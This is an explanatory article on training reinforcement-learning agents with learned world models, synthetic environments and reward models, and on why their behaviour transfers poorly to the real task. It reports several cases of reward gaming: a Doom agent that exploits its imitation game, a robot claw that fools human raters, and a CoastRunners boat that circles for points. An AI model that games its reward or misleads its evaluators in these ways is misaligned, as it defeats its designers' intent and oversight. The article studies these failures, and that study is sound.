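# Training reinforcement-learning agents on learned environments and rewards, and how their behaviour can differ on the real task

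## What it means to train an agent on a stand-in for the real task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. In the simplest arrangement, the agent trains on the same task its designers will later judge it on. In many projects, the agent instead trains with a neural network that imitates the task, supplies the reward, or does both, and it attempts the real task only afterwards.

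The real environment is the task on which designers finally judge the agent, even if that task is a video game or a physics simulator. A proxy is anything that replaces the real environment or its reward during training. Transfer is how well behaviour learned on the proxy works in the real environment.

### The basic terms, on a robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), explains the basic terms using a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each time step the agent observes a state, which here is just whether the battery charge is high or low. It then picks an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or (on a low battery) drive home and recharge. The environment moves to a new state, a change called a transition, and produces a reward. The reward is +1 for each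 can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

Searching with a high battery leaves the charge high with probability α and low otherwise. Searching with a low battery leaves the charge low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies, and the rescuers recharge it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may itself involve chance. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

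G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards count for less as they get further away. At γ = 0.9, an unending reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 10; at γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Some tasks, such as playing a game or going through a maze, divide into separate runs that end, called episodes. For these tasks, the return can be an undiscounted sum of rewards.

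A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so designers have to define the state to include everything from the past that matters for the future.

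With numbers filled in, the robot's problem has an answer that anyone can check by hand. Suppose a search finds two cans on average and a wait brings one, with α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Write V(high) and V(low) for the expected return from each battery state. A policy that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one satisfies

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(high) + 0.2 × V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

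which gives V(high) ≈ 16.9. A policy that searches in both states has a different second line,

V(low) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(low) + 0.5 × V(high)]

and its V(high) comes to about 13.8. Recharging is the better habit, and an agent that practised long enough in the real office would find that out, at the price of a good many rescues.

### Why designers do not simply use the real task

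Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, point out that almost all real systems are so slow, fragile or expensive that their data is hard to collect. On the slower systems, a single time step lasts from an hour to several months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward can arrive months after the action. Often only one copy of the system exists, so the usual method of running thousands in parallel isn't possible. An agent can also damage a physical system and its surroundings while exploring.

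Recent surveys list much the same problems. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) adds that physical robots are difficult to reset between attempts. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) applies the argument to software agents as well, since online services are hard to copy in batches and mistakes in a live system can be hard to undo. It also notes that the real environment shows the outcome only of the action the agent took, not of the alternatives.

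The older remedy is a simulator that engineers write by hand, but many systems don't have one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give data-centre cooling and the handling of deformable objects as examples too complex to model properly. A network fitted to data can be used instead. More recently, *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) proposed using a large language model to simulate the environment, because purpose-built training environments are laborious to make and break easily.

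A proxy does not always reduce the total amount of real interaction, though. In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues needed more real interaction to produce one of their proxies than to train an agent directly. The saving comes later, when the finished proxy trains further agents without any real interaction.

### The kinds of proxy

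A proxy can replace an MDP's dynamics (the transition function P), its reward function R, or both. Proxies also differ in what their designers fit them to, and this matters at least as much as which part they replace.

| Proxy | What it replaces | What designers fit it to |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Dynamics, often the reward too | Error in predicting what the real environment does next |
| Synthetic environment | Dynamics and reward | Real score of the agents that train on it |
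| Reward network | Reward, or an addition to it | How fast and how well agents that train with it solve the real task |
| Reward model | Reward | Preference judgements, typically by people |
| Language model as environment | Dynamics, sometimes the reward too | Text in general, with little or no data from the task itself |

What a stand-in is fitted to determines which of its errors get corrected. A world model trained on recordings of a game has to predict the scenery as well as the monsters, and nothing in its training corrects its errors about situations missing from the recordings. A synthetic environment can look nothing like the real one, as long as agents trained in it score well on the real task. When a reward is learned from preference judgements, training doesn't correct errors that the judges couldn't see.

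### Three mismatches

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. When an agent is trained on a proxy, each policy has two expected returns, J_proxy(π) on the proxy and J_real(π) on the real task. Training searches for the policy with the highest J_proxy. The agent's designers care about that policy's J_real, and may also care about something that neither number measures.

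The most familiar problem is wrong dynamics. A world model for the can-collecting robot might be correct in every detail except β, the chance of surviving a search on a low battery, which it sets to 0.95 instead of the true 0.5. The recharging policy's proxy return still equals its true return of 16.9, because that policy never searches on a low battery. The policy that always searches has a proxy return of 18.6, so training picks it, even though it earns 13.8 in the real office.

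In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a network that imitated a level of the video game Doom. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, and even made half-formed fireballs vanish, which the real game does not allow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode among 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour.

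The reward can be wrong even when the dynamics are exact. If the designers of the robot's proxy leave out the −3 reward for a flat battery and change nothing else, the proxy return of the always-search policy rises to 17.5, which again exceeds 16.9. The resulting policy is the same as before, but a better model of the battery would not prevent it.

A 2017 robot-claw experiment, also in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, shows this with a learned reward. People watched pairs of clips and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object, and the agent trained on a reward inferred from their choices. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

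The real environment's own reward can also fail to capture what the designers want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, although the aim of the game is to bring an amulet back from the bottom of the dungeon. Neither case involved a learned proxy, and an agent trained on a perfect copy of CoastRunners would also have learned to circle in the lagoon.

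Comparing J_real with J_proxy does not reveal this third mismatch. When the dynamics or rewards are wrong, running the trained policy in the real environment shows that J_real is far below J_proxy. The CoastRunners agent, however, has an excellent real return, so somebody has to watch the boat to notice the problem.

The distinction between a faulty environment and a faulty reward is not always sharp. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in a StarCraft II benchmark that learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program, which was fairly competent, then took over and won their battles. The benchmark's designers changed the rules at the boundary, but they could equally have penalised the agents for leaving, in which case one would attribute the same behaviour to faulty rewards.

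### Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, in an article on monetary policy. Karwowski and colleagues give a more specific version for reinforcement learning, in which optimising an imperfect proxy improves performance on the true objective up to a point, then makes it worse.

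Three policies are enough to see the mechanism.

| Policy | J_real | J_proxy | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 12 | +10 |

Training on the proxy selects policy C, which has a real return of 2, when B would have given 10. The proxy is exact for A and off by one for B, so a designer who tested it only on those two policies would have had good reason to trust it.

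Training selects C because the proxy overrates it. If C's proxy return had been 8, which is still six too high, training would have chosen B and nobody would have noticed the error. Maximisation favours whichever policies the proxy overrates most, so a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for the one policy that training selects. The same numbers could also describe a single training run that passes from A through B to C. Somebody watching only the proxy return would see steady progress from 8 to 9 to 12, while the real return rises from 8 to 10 and then falls to 2.

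Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true return and then lowers it. They built many small MDPs (grids, trees, random transition tables), drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair into proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true return, which rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The drop was milder for agents with a short horizon. The dynamics were exact, so this figure covers only errors in the reward, and results from random rewards may not apply to carefully designed ones. Still, the study suggests that the effect can occur without unusual circumstances.

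### From Dyna to evolved environments

Practising on a learned model is older than deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a family of agents that alternate between the real environment and a model of it that they learn as they go. After a real step, the agent updates both the model and its policy. In a hypothetical step, the model supplies the next state and the reward, and the agent updates its policy with the same learning rule.

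Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* summarizes results from a test in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. The agents took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. Those taking 100 had generally found the shortest path by the fourth trip. The agent taking none had learned only the last step before the goal by halfway through its second trip.

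Sutton also tested what happens when the model goes out of date. After 3,000 steps, a shortcut opened in a maze the agents already knew, and two of the three versions of Dyna never found it. Their models still had a wall there, so the agents kept to the old route and never had the experience that would have corrected the mistake. The third version added a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time. It found the shortcut, but received reward at a slightly lower rate while the maze stayed the same. A model error that makes a good option look bad can therefore last indefinitely, because the agent avoids that option.

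Dyna mixed real and hypothetical experience throughout training. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom agent entirely inside the learned model, then moved the finished policy to the game. They credit the main concepts to a series of papers from 1990 to 2015. Later work applied this approach to much longer tasks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used only recordings to train an agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

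All of these systems fit the model to what the real environment does, but Ferreira and colleagues did not require this. Their inner loop trains an agent on a synthetic environment. The outer loop scores that agent on the real task and uses an evolutionary search to change the environment so that the next agents score higher. J_real therefore shapes the proxy from the start, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber used it to test their Doom agent after training inside the model.

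## How small model errors become large losses of return

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Given the size of a model's errors on a single step, the lemma bounds how far a policy's return in the model can be from its return in the real environment. This can help a designer judge how accurate a learned model must be before training an agent on it.

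Kearns and Singh studied an agent that explores an unknown environment and keeps statistics on the states it visits. They used the lemma to calculate how many visits make those statistics good enough to plan with. In their proof, this number grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Their version limits the error of each transition probability separately. Later authors restated the lemma in terms of the total error per state, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the short proof that follows.

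### The simulation lemma, step by step

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the policy is fixed. Let V(s) be the policy's value in state s, meaning its expected return from that state onwards in the real environment, and let V̂(s) be its value in the model. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in expected reward in any state, and ε_P its largest error in the next-state probabilities. The error ε_P is measured by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities. If the model sends the agent to the wrong state half a percent of the time, one probability is 0.005 too low and another 0.005 too high, so the distance is 0.01.

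The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

The same equation holds in the model, with R̂, P̂ and V̂. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), splits the difference into three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

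The reward difference is at most ε_R. The sum at the end averages the value errors of the next states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state.

With rewards between 0 and 1, every V(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range from each V(s′) leaves the sum in the middle unchanged, because the real and the predicted probabilities both add up to 1. The shifted values are at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in absolute value, so this part is at most γε_P/(2(1−γ)).

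In the state with the largest error, therefore,

D ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and moving γD to the left gives the lemma:

D ≤ [ε_R + γε_P/(2(1−γ))] / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_P = 0.01, the numerator is 0.495, and dividing it by 1−γ = 0.01 gives 49.5. The highest possible return is 100, so a model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step might misjudge a policy's return by about half the maximum. With exact transitions, a reward error of 0.01 could change the estimate by at most 1. Transition errors can matter more because a wrong state can affect every reward after it, not just the reward at one step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the loss from transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count.

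### The tightest possible bound

The proof above is too pessimistic over long horizons. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, and these shares eventually add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and the predicted distributions over states. At least 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_P/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. This leads to a smaller bound:

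D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2))

With exact rewards and ε_P = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| γ | Highest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999 the original bound is about five times the highest possible return, which makes it useless.

Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches their bound exactly. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0. In the real environment, an agent that starts in the rewarding state stays there, for a return of 100 (at γ = 0.99). In the model, it moves to the zero-reward state with probability 0.005 per step and never leaves, so its return is 66.9. No tighter bound is therefore possible without further assumptions about the environment or the model. The example also works with the roles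 reversed, where the model predicts a return of 100 and the real environment gives 66.9, which is more dangerous for a designer.

A worst-case bound can be much larger than the error in a particular case. If the worthless state in the example always led straight back to the rewarding one, both in the model and in reality, the same transition error would change the return by about 0.5 instead of 33.1. A small bound guarantees a small error, but the error can also be small when the bound is large. Its size depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from the events the model gets wrong.

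### From one policy to the policy that training picks

The lemma concerns a single policy in two environments, but the designer's loss is the difference in real return between two policies, the one that scores best in the model and the one that is really best. Suppose every policy's return in the model is within 5 of its real return. The best policy has a real return of 60 and a return of 55 in the model. Another policy has a real return of 51 and a return of 56 in the model. Training selects the second policy, so the designer loses 9 in real return.

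The loss can approach 10, twice the model's largest error, because the model can underestimate the best policy's return while overestimating another's. It cannot exceed 10, because a policy more than 10 worse than the best would still score lower in the model. In the example with γ = 0.99, doubling the original bound gives a loss of up to 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives 66.2.

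Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state the result for episodes of fixed length. If an episode has H steps and the simulator misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2H²ε. With 100 steps and ε = 0.005, this bound equals the entire available return. In their test on a robot arm, a policy that solved a puck-pushing task in simulation failed in all six real trials. When they instead used the simulator to train a varied set of exploration policies, and let the robot learn from the data these collected, it succeeded in all six.

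The lemma's condition is also hard to check, because it concerns the largest error in any state, and designers can usually measure only an average error on recordings. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Recordings made by an older policy may contain few of those states and actions. For instance, recordings of the can-collecting robot's recharging policy would have shown no error in the robot's faulty battery model. The 2022 survey gives another version, with a separate term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

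### Why the best-looking policy is usually overrated

Selecting the policy that the model rates highest adds to the error, even when the model has no systematic bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this effect for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, its true value is on average lower than that estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased.

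*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces examples in which every option is worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. A formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for 1,000 options and about 4.9 for a million.

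Suppose 1,000 policies all have a real return of 50, and a model estimates their returns with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to earn about 66 but will actually earn 50. The errors average out to nearly zero across the thousand policies, so someone who checked a random sample would find nothing wrong.

Ben-Haim's proof compares the selected policy, c, with the truly best policy, b. The estimated return of c is at least as high as that of b, or training would have selected b. The real return of c is at most that of b. The model therefore overestimates c by at least as much as it overestimates b. The error for b averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the choice of b doesn't depend on them. The average overestimate of c must therefore be zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed,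 or even independent.

The size of this effect depends on the policies being compared and the errors in their estimated returns. Smith and Winkler note that equally good options are in a sense the worst case, and that the disappointment shrinks as the true values spread apart. It also shrinks when errors are positively correlated, for instance because several estimates share one mistaken assumption. Policies that visit many of the same states in one model will share many of its errors, so 1,000 of them probably amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But training can search through far more than 1,000 policies, and a network's mistakes need not follow a normal distribution. Errors can therefore exceed three standard deviations, as with the vanishing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model.

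Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. This corrects the forecast without changing the ranking if all estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior. When some estimates are less certain than others, the correction pulls them further and can change which option is chosen. Ben-Haim objects that the method requires someone to supply the probability distributions, which seems a fair concern when a neural network is used in states absent from its training data.

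### Errors accumulate over long rollouts

In a rollout, the model's output at one step becomes its input at the next, so errors can accumulate. Lobel and Parr's overlap formula guarantees that, with ε_P = 0.01, the real and predicted distributions overlap by at least 95 percent after 10 steps. The guaranteed overlap falls to 61 percent after 100 steps and 8 percent after 500.

Those figures assume that the error per step never exceeds ε_P. A learned network's error may exceed ε_P once a rollout drifts into states unlike any in the training data. An error at step 20 can then increase the error at step 21.

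Many algorithms therefore keep rollouts short. The 2022 survey links the squared horizon in the lemma to the practice of limiting rollouts to fewer than about ten steps. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes one widely used method, Model-Based Policy Optimization. The algorithm picks a state that the agent has visited in the real environment, runs the model forward a few steps from there, and adds the result to the agent's real experience. Because each rollout is short and starts from a real state, errors have little time to build up. The drawbacks are that the agent must keep visiting the real environment and the algorithm must separately estimate the rewards that come after a rollout ends.

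### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that making a model as accurate as possible does not reliably lead to a high return. Designers usually fit a model to maximise the likelihood of the observed next states, then use it to maximise reward. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these two aims objective mismatch.

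"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared prediction quality with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. A controller used each model to plan its actions. Controllers tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs, but reward showed no clear trend with likelihood on data covering the whole range of states. In a further cartpole test, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest prediction error, so stopping at the lowest error would not have produced the best controller.

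Lambert and colleagues then took a good cartpole model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the controller's reward, with a heavy penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that a model can have a good likelihood and still lead to poor control, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. However, a CartPole model that Ferreira and colleagues fitted by ordinary supervised learning also failed as an environment for training agents.

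Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Data too close to that path also hurt, because the resulting model handled small deviations poorly. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, the model learns to make its predictions look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where they don't. Their algorithm was competitive with earlier methods and did better on some tasks that are hard to explore. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey such fixes in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still describe how best to learn a model as an unresolved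 question.

### Inaccurate models that yield the right policy

A model can also be badly wrong about the world and still produce the right behaviour. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state of value 10 or a state of value 20, but the model predicts that it always leads to a third state, of value 15. The L1 error is 2, the largest possible, so the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. But the expected value of the next state is 15 in both cases, so an agent that ranks actions by expected return loses nothing by using the model.

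An exact form of the lemma, which Jamieson presents in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, makes the reason visible. With known rewards, and with Q for a policy's value after a given first action,

Q − Q̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

The inverse matrix adds up discounted visits to each state and action in the model. The transition error P − P̂ appears only in its product with V, so an error that leaves the expected value of the next state unchanged contributes nothing.

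*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a criterion for choosing models. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator T_π computes the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions if T_π v is the same in both models for every policy and function in those sets. Enlarging the sets rules out more models, until only a perfect one is left.

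The training criterion matters most when a network is too small to model the environment fully. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximizing likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. In experiments on a four-room grid, a catching game and cart-pole, they also limited the models' capacity. Policies trained on value-equivalent models generally got higher returns in the real environment than policies trained on likelihood-fitted models, especially when capacity was severely limited.

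A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give every policy its true value. Many models can meet this requirement, including ones that are arbitrarily wrong about irrelevant features such as the background of an image. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment, because every policy has the same value in both. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the training objective of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, limits the error in these values. Modifying MuZero based on this analysis brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

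The guarantee holds if the model is right about every deterministic policy, but leaving out even one can break it if that one is the only optimal policy. Estimating the true values also takes real experience or computation.

A model tailored to one task may also be of little use for the next. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model which fits only the current policy's experience is often acceptable when the task stays fixed. After a change, the agent needs accurate predictions for the states its policy now reaches, which the old data may not cover.

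## Training inside a world model that predicts the environment

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom agent for whole episodes inside a learned model, which gives the model's errors the most time to build up. The agent played the real game only after training ended. Most later methods keep rollouts short, collect more data from the real environment during training, or do both.

### Learning Doom from recordings of random play

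In the level they used, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a variational autoencoder on the frames. This network compresses each frame into a code, z, of 64 numbers and is trained to rebuild the frame from z.

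They then trained a recurrent network to predict how the codes change. The network carries a memory h from one step to the next. Given the current code, the agent's action and h, it outputs the probability that the player dies and a probability distribution over the next code. This distribution is a weighted mixture of bell curves, so it can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing.

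The controller, which chooses the actions, multiplies z and h by a table of only 1,088 weights, while the encoder has 4.4 million parameters and the predictor has 1.7 million. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES tests batches of weights and shifts its search towards those that keep the agent alive longest.

During this search, the predictor replaces the game. It samples the next code from its distribution, the controller chooses an action, and the cycle repeats without any images. In the real game, the encoder turns each frame into a code, and the controller chooses an action as before.

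*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports that an agent trained inside a world model averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The best score on the public leaderboard was 820. The model was good enough to train this agent even though it could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room.

A world model can also help an agent without replacing its environment. In a car-racing experiment with the same three parts, the controller trained in the game itself, and the predictor only supplied its memory h as an extra input. The average score was 632 with the image codes alone and 906 with h added, just above the 900 needed to solve the task.

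### Exploiting the model, and the effect of randomness

The early Doom agents that made fireballs vanish had access to more than the screen a human player sees. Their controller also read h, which is in effect the internal memory of the imitation game. The search could therefore find movements that steered this memory into states where fireballs did not form. These states were unlike those in the recordings, so training had never corrected the predictor's errors there.

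Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by adjusting its temperature, τ, which controls how random its predictions are. The usual scheme raises each weight in the mixture to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a 10 percent chance that a monster fires at τ = 1. The chance falls to about 1.2 percent at τ = 0.5 and about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1, and rises to nearly 16 percent at τ = 1.3. A higher temperature also widens each bell curve in the mixture.

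They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game (average steps survived, ± standard deviation).

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
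| Leaderboard best | – | 820 ± 58 |

At τ = 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy gets a near-perfect score, so the search doesn't favour policies that dodge, and the selected policy does slightly worse than random play in the real game. This failure is due more to the danger missing from the model than to the agent finding a clever exploit.

At higher temperatures, the model generates fireballs again, and exploits become less reliable because a movement that suppresses fireballs has to work across many random continuations. At τ = 1.15, the model is harder than the real game, and the policy scores higher in the real game than in training.

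Too much randomness makes the model so difficult that the agent learns less. Fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies through bad luck, so its score depends less on how well it plays. At τ = 1.30, the agent's score on the real task drops to 753, barely enough to count as solving it. The policy is also more cautious, and its scores vary much less.

The temperature with the highest score in the model, 0.10, had the lowest score of the five in the real game, so finding the best one, 1.15, required real test scores. Adding randomness also does not correct the model's systematic errors. Like domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings during training, it mainly penalises policies that depend on precise details.

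### Short rollouts and fresh data

Random play covers enough of this Doom level to train a usable model. In harder tasks, an agent reaches some situations only after it has learned to act well. For such tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly collecting data in the real environment and retraining the model and the policy. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, since data from those situations could improve the model most.

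*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which regularly retrains its model on the growing store of real data and uses it to generate short rollouts from real states. Each rollout follows the current policy for k steps. The model is an ensemble of separately trained networks, and a randomly chosen member makes each prediction, so a policy cannot rely on the quirks of a single network.

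Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's real return. With its terms collected, it reads

J_real ≥ J_branch − [2r_max/(1−γ)] × [γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m]

J_branch is the return under the short-rollout scheme, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the ε_π term, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but increase the ε_m term.

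With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the formula gives a best rollout length of about 70 steps if ε_m is 0.05, and 11 steps if ε_m is 0.09. Once ε_m reaches about 0.1, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. The formula provides no useful guarantee at these values. If rewards are at most 1, the highest possible return is 100, but even with 70-step rollouts the formula allows a loss of about 1,690.

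Under an earlier version of the bound, which had no direct measure of ε_m for the new policy, the best choice was always k = 0. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the model's training data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which is their main justification for using the model.

In tests on simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it needed 300,000 real steps to match what the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) achieved in 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

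Janner and colleagues also compared the policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment. The two were highly correlated on Hopper, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. The short rollouts apparently gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the model.

MBPO assumes that the agent's mistakes in the real environment are tolerable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that data from the real environment determines where the model is accurate and supplies the states from which rollouts start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that policy updates often use 5 to 20 times as much model-generated data as real data, but that the real data remains essential as a check on the model.

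Retraining the world model on the new policy's data corrects only the errors that the policy encounters, which is why most of Sutton's agents missed the new shortcut in their maze.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Sometimes a designer has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The agent then cannot discover the model's errors by acting. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead lowered the reward wherever the model seemed unreliable:

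r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The justification starts from an exact expression for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. Each step in the model contributes the true value of the state the model predicts minus the true value of the state that would really follow. The gap is γ times the discounted sum of these differences.

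Each difference is at most c times the distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions, where c = r_max/(1−γ) is a limit on how large a value can be. If u is never smaller than that distance, setting λ = γc covers every possible error. The return in the penalised model is then never higher than the real return, so training raises a floor under real performance. The resulting policy π̂ satisfies

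J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λε_u(π) for every policy π

where ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u along the path that π takes in the model. This total should be small for the policy that made the recordings, so π̂ should do roughly as well or better.

The can-collecting robot's faulty battery model made constant searching look like the best policy. Subtracting slightly more than 0.3 from the reward for each low-battery search makes recharging the better policy in the model, as it is in the real environment.

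The guarantee requires that u never underestimates the error, and no practical estimate ensures this. Yu and colleagues trained an ensemble whose members predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. They used the largest predicted standard deviation as u, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. They also tuned λ by hand instead of using its theoretical value. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that value is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from the reward for a step.

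MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots in D4RL, a benchmark where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert 100. On one set from the two-legged Walker2d, for instance, MOPO scored 44.6 and MBPO 7.6. On the remaining set, from Hopper, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while imitating the recordings gave 111.9.

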